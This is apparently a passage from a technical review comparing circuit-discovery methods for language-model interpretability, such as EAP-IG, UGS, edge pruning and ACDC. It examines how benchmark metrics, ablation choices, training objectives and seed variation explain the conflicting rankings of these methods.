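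Hanna and colleagues' results suggest that exact patching is probably not a poor method in general. On IOI, its circuits quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, well above both attribution methods. It also led on a gender-bias task for circuits of up to 500 edges, but not clearly on Greater-Than or on naming a country's capital. The 0.28 is probably specific to that one model or run. Running ACDC on the same model, or exact patching on the 16 InterpBench models, would test this.

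### How little small circuits count in CMD

Li and Janson found UGS far ahead of EAP on IOI in GPT-2 small, but MIB gives both methods a CMD of 0.03 on the same task and model. The most likely reason is circuit size. Li and Janson compared circuits of at most a few thousand edges, whereas MIB covers sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges on a linear scale. The claims for edge pruning also concern small circuits, with about 0.5% to 7% of the edges.

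Among the strips that make up CMD, the five up to 5% of the edges have a total width of

0.001 + 0.003 + 0.005 + 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.049.

If a method's circuits recover nothing at sizes up to 5%, this adds only 0.049 to its CMD. On a logarithmic scale, like the one Arora and colleagues use for compactness, sizes up to 5% would make up more than half of the range.

| Circuit size | Share of the range, linear scale | Share of the range, logarithmic scale |
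|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 5% | 5% | 57% |
| 5% to 20% | 15% | 20% |
| 20% to 100% | 80% | 23% |

Hanna and colleagues' IOI results illustrate how the linear scale can shrink a clear difference between methods. If attribution has a faithfulness of 0.6 and exact patching 0.8 for all circuits up to 1,000 edges (3.1% of the graph), attribution's shortfall from 1 adds 0.4 × 0.031 ≈ 0.012 to its CMD, and exact patching's adds 0.2 × 0.031 ≈ 0.006. MIB's tables round to two decimals, which can hide the difference of 0.006.

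Very different methods can also have the same CMD of 0.03. Each measured size is weighted by half the combined width of the strips on either side of it, so the six sizes up to 5% have a total weight of 0.074. One method could have a faithfulness of 0.6 at all six and match the model perfectly at larger sizes, for a CMD of 0.4 × 0.074 ≈ 0.03. Another could match the model perfectly except at 20% and 50% of the edges, where its faithfulness is 0.95. Those two sizes have a total weight of 0.6, so its CMD is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. The second method is much better for finding circuits small enough to study by hand.

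The arithmetic is certain, but we can only infer that it contributes to the tie between UGS and EAP, because a CMD value doesn't show the faithfulness at each circuit size. Arora and colleagues came closest to testing this when they averaged over the logarithm of circuit size and MAttr's large lead over integrated gradients mostly disappeared. But they also replaced the logit difference with the share of prompts on which the circuit scores the original answer above the alternative, so the switch to a logarithmic scale may account for only part of the drop in MAttr's lead.

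Circuit size can't explain every result, either. CMD gives small circuits little weight, which hides differences between methods but can't by itself rank UGS behind EAP-IG. On multiple choice in Qwen-2.5, UGS has a CMD of 0.20. If f stays between 0 and 2, the six sizes up to 5% contribute at most 0.074 of that, so larger circuits must contribute at least 0.12.

### One ranking for every size

UGS may do worse on large circuits because its masks were trained to find small ones. Mueller and colleagues trained one UGS mask for each task and model, using a single penalty, and took circuits of every size from the resulting ranking. Gupta and colleagues instead retrained SP's masks for each penalty, and Bhaskar and colleagues retrained edge pruning's masks for each target sparsity.

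Suppose UGS training keeps 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. MIB's 20% circuit has 6,498 edges, about 85% of which training rejected, and the share rises to about 94% in the 50% circuit, which has 16,245. Nearly all the rejected edges end training with a probability close to 0, so small differences between these probabilities determine which ones the circuit includes. The penalty lowers all of these probabilities, and nothing in the loss rewards a sensible order among them.

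Adding rejected edges can make a good circuit worse. In an earlier example, two edges each carried a 1 and the receiver used only the difference between them, so a mask can rightly remove both. As the circuit grows, one of them returns before the other because edges are added in ranked order. Until the second returns, the receiver's result is off by 1. If that pushes the model towards the correct answer, f rises above 1, which is the kind of error that UGS makes on multiple choice.

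Attribution methods also use one ranking for all sizes, but that ranking may suit large circuits better. EAP takes its gradients in the intact model, and a circuit with half of the edges probably resembles that model more than one with 1% does. If so, MIB favours attribution both by giving large circuits more weight and by the way it obtains the mask's ranking. This fits the results of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where EAP-IG did far worse than ACDC when both had to return very small circuits.

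Arora and colleagues tested part of the explanation on two other mask methods and found that training a separate mask for each circuit size improved both CPR and compactness. Repeating the experiment with UGS would show how much of its CMD comes from using a single ranking. MIB's rules allow this, since a team may submit nine separate circuits.

The single ranking evidently does no serious harm on IOI, where UGS has a CMD of 0.03 on both models. Geng and colleagues also used edge SP to produce circuits of sizes it had not trained for, and these still gave the full model's answer on 98.2% of prompts. The single ranking is therefore a plausible explanation for the multiple-choice results but is not needed to explain results elsewhere.

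### The training objective

Edge pruning and UGS minimise the KL divergence from the full model, and the papers that introduced them also use it as their main score. MIB instead scores circuits by the logit difference between two answers. The evidence that this difference helps explain the rankings is fairly direct, because several experiments have changed the objective without changing the search method. ACDC's AUROC on Greater-Than nearly halved when Conmy and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the task metric.

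Hanna and colleagues found that whether exact patching beat attribution depended on the task and the objective. On IOI, exact patching did better only when it scored edges by logit difference rather than KL divergence. On a task where the model has to complete "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems", EAP-IG with the KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit with at most 2,000 edges, and exact patching did not with either objective. Hanna and colleagues warn that this circuit may score highly because it leaves out important heads that work against the right answer.

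The difference between UGS and MAttr masks on CPR also seems to reflect their training objectives. UGS trains masks to match the model, while MAttr trains them to raise the logit difference. Arad and colleagues likewise found that the best method in the shared task depended on the metric.

The training objective explains less about the CMD scores. A circuit that matches the model's whole output distribution also matches the logit difference between the two answers, so a mask trained on the KL divergence should do well on CMD. The main exception is when the model is nearly certain of its answer, because a large change in the logits then barely changes the divergence. The table has no results for UGS or edge pruning retrained on the logit difference, so the size of the objective's effect on those two methods is unknown.

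### When the ablation changes the correct circuit

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* divides an ablation experiment into six choices:

- how finely to divide the model;
- whether to replace nodes, edges or whole paths;
- what to replace them with;
- whether to treat each token position separately;
- whether to remove information from the original prompt or restore it to the altered one;
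- whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model.

No two of the seven earlier studies that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders examined had made the same choices throughout.

Even the way scores are averaged can change the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences for IOI over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the first calculation gives 100%. The second averages 75% and 200%, which gives 137.5%.

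The replacement value also changes what a score of zero means. In one task, Pythia-2.8B has to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller, Chughtai and Saunders ablated the whole model with averages, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. With counterfactual ablation, it was never right, because the altered prompt always named an athlete from a different sport.

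The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct, not just how a fixed circuit scores. In the compiled running-fraction program, the program uses the edge from the input to the attention head only for the position of each token. Counterfactual ablation substitutes the positions from another input, which are identical, so the program still works. Zero ablation removes the positions and breaks the program. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under counterfactual ablation.

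Conmy and colleagues had included the edge in their reference circuit but searched with counterfactual ablation, so even a perfect search would have missed it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders corrected the reference circuits for this program and the list reversal, and changed SP and HISP to work on edges. ACDC, edge SP and edge HISP then recovered both circuits perfectly.

This is the most convincing test of any explanation here. In 2023, ACDC recovered neither circuit with counterfactual ablation. It already worked on edges, so most of its improvement must come from the corrected references. For SP and HISP, the result combines the effects of the correction and of moving from nodes to edges. Since all three methods now get perfect scores, the two programs no longer provide evidence about which is best.

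A mismatched reference is less likely to explain the later conflicts. The known circuits in InterpBench and MIB come from training with swapped activations, which is the same intervention as counterfactual ablation. If a mismatch were the main problem on MIB's known-circuit model, EAP should do best with counterfactual ablation, but it did slightly better with mean ablation.

The choice between node masks and edge masks also matters mostly for the older results. Gupta and colleagues found that edge SP did better than node SP on InterpBench, although the evidence is not strong after correcting for multiple comparisons. This choice can't explain why edge SP, edge pruning and UGS have different benchmark results, because all three mask edges.

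### Overlap and faithfulness

InterpBench scores a method by how well it recovers the known edges, whereas MIB and the mask papers mainly score the circuit's behaviour. Hanna and colleagues tested how closely the two kinds of score agree, and found that a circuit can have most of the right components and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour. The smallest EAP circuit that included at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%, and the corresponding circuit for Greater-Than had 51%.

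Including the right heads isn't enough if the edges between them are missing. On subject–verb agreement, EAP scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP too low, even though the task depends on it. Many heads in its circuits also had no incoming edges, so they received only counterfactual input. When Hanna and colleagues removed these heads, nothing was left of the 100- and 200-edge circuits. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more with exact patching's circuit than EAP-IG's did, but it was much less faithful than EAP-IG's.

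A single missing edge has almost no effect on AUROC. If a known circuit has 250 edges and a method ranks 249 of them perfectly but puts the last one at the bottom, it orders 249/250 of the pairs of circuit and non-circuit edges correctly, for an AUROC of 0.996. If that edge is the only route from the input to the rest of the circuit, faithfulness can be 0 at every circuit size too small to include it.

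Faithfulness and AUROC can also favour different methods. EAP's ranking of all edges agreed with exact patching more closely than EAP-IG's did. EAP-IG's top edges overlapped more with those from exact patching only for about the first 50, but its circuits were more faithful on most tasks. Hanna and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG scores the most critical edges correctly. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, so a method that is most accurate on the top edges could do worse on AUROC than the faithfulness of its circuits would suggest. This did not happen on InterpBench, where EAP-IG also had a much higher AUROC than EAP.

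Hanna and colleagues also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. Node overlap explained 74% of the variation in faithfulness, but most of that comes from the extreme cases. The circuits for naming categories and for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit recovered 61% of the performance on the capital task, while the capital circuit recovered 20% of the performance on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference.

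Experiments therefore show that overlap and faithfulness measure different things. It is less clear whether this difference explains edge SP's modest result on InterpBench. Geng and colleagues scored edge SP by behaviour on other InterpBench models, and it was again close to ACDC and behind EAP-IG. Masks showed no advantage under this different kind of score, at least on these small models.

### Variation across seeds and samples

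Some of the disagreement could be due to chance, because both masks and attribution return different circuits on repeated searches. Edge pruning circuits from different seeds mostly shared between 67% and 82% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues found a similar overlap for EAP-IG on resampled prompts. Their Jaccard overlap of 56% means that two circuits of equal size share 2 × 0.56/1.56, or about 72%, of their edges.

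These figures don't show that one family is more stable than the other. Bhaskar and colleagues changed the seed for edge pruning but kept the same prompts, while EAP-IG has no seed, so its circuits varied only with the prompts. Edge pruning's circuits could vary more if the prompts were resampled as well. ACDC isn't stable either, because its circuits depend on the order in which it tests edges.

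Variation between seeds probably affects some scores more than others. Edge pruning's KL divergence barely changed between seeds, so the choice of seed can't explain the large differences in the faithfulness comparisons. Scores for recovering particular edges should vary more, because different seeds select different edges. InterpBench reduces this problem by using 16 models. MIB has only one model with a known circuit, and its table gives a single value for each method with no measure of spread.

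Unstable signs could affect attribution's CPR. The edges whose EAP-IG scores changed sign between data samples in Nikankin and colleagues' experiment usually have small scores, so they fall near the middle of a signed ranking. If about half of all scores are positive, MIB cuts the ranking there to make its 50% circuit, which accounts for 40% of CPR. This would fit the gains in CPR, some of them tiny, that Nikankin and colleagues got by removing unstable edges.

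Differences between test prompts also add noise. For the hand-found IOI circuit, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that faithfulness varied by up to 50 percentage points across the middle half of the prompts, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. If we ignore these outliers and assume a normal distribution, the standard deviation is about 37 points. The standard error is then about 5 points on MIB's multiple-choice test set, which has 50 prompts, and about 1 point on its IOI test set, which has 1,000.

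This is a rough guide, since multiple-choice prompts may vary less and all methods are tested on the same ones. Even so, UGS's CMD on multiple choice is 0.15 worse than that of EAP-IG on activations, a gap that is probably too large to come from noise in the test prompts.
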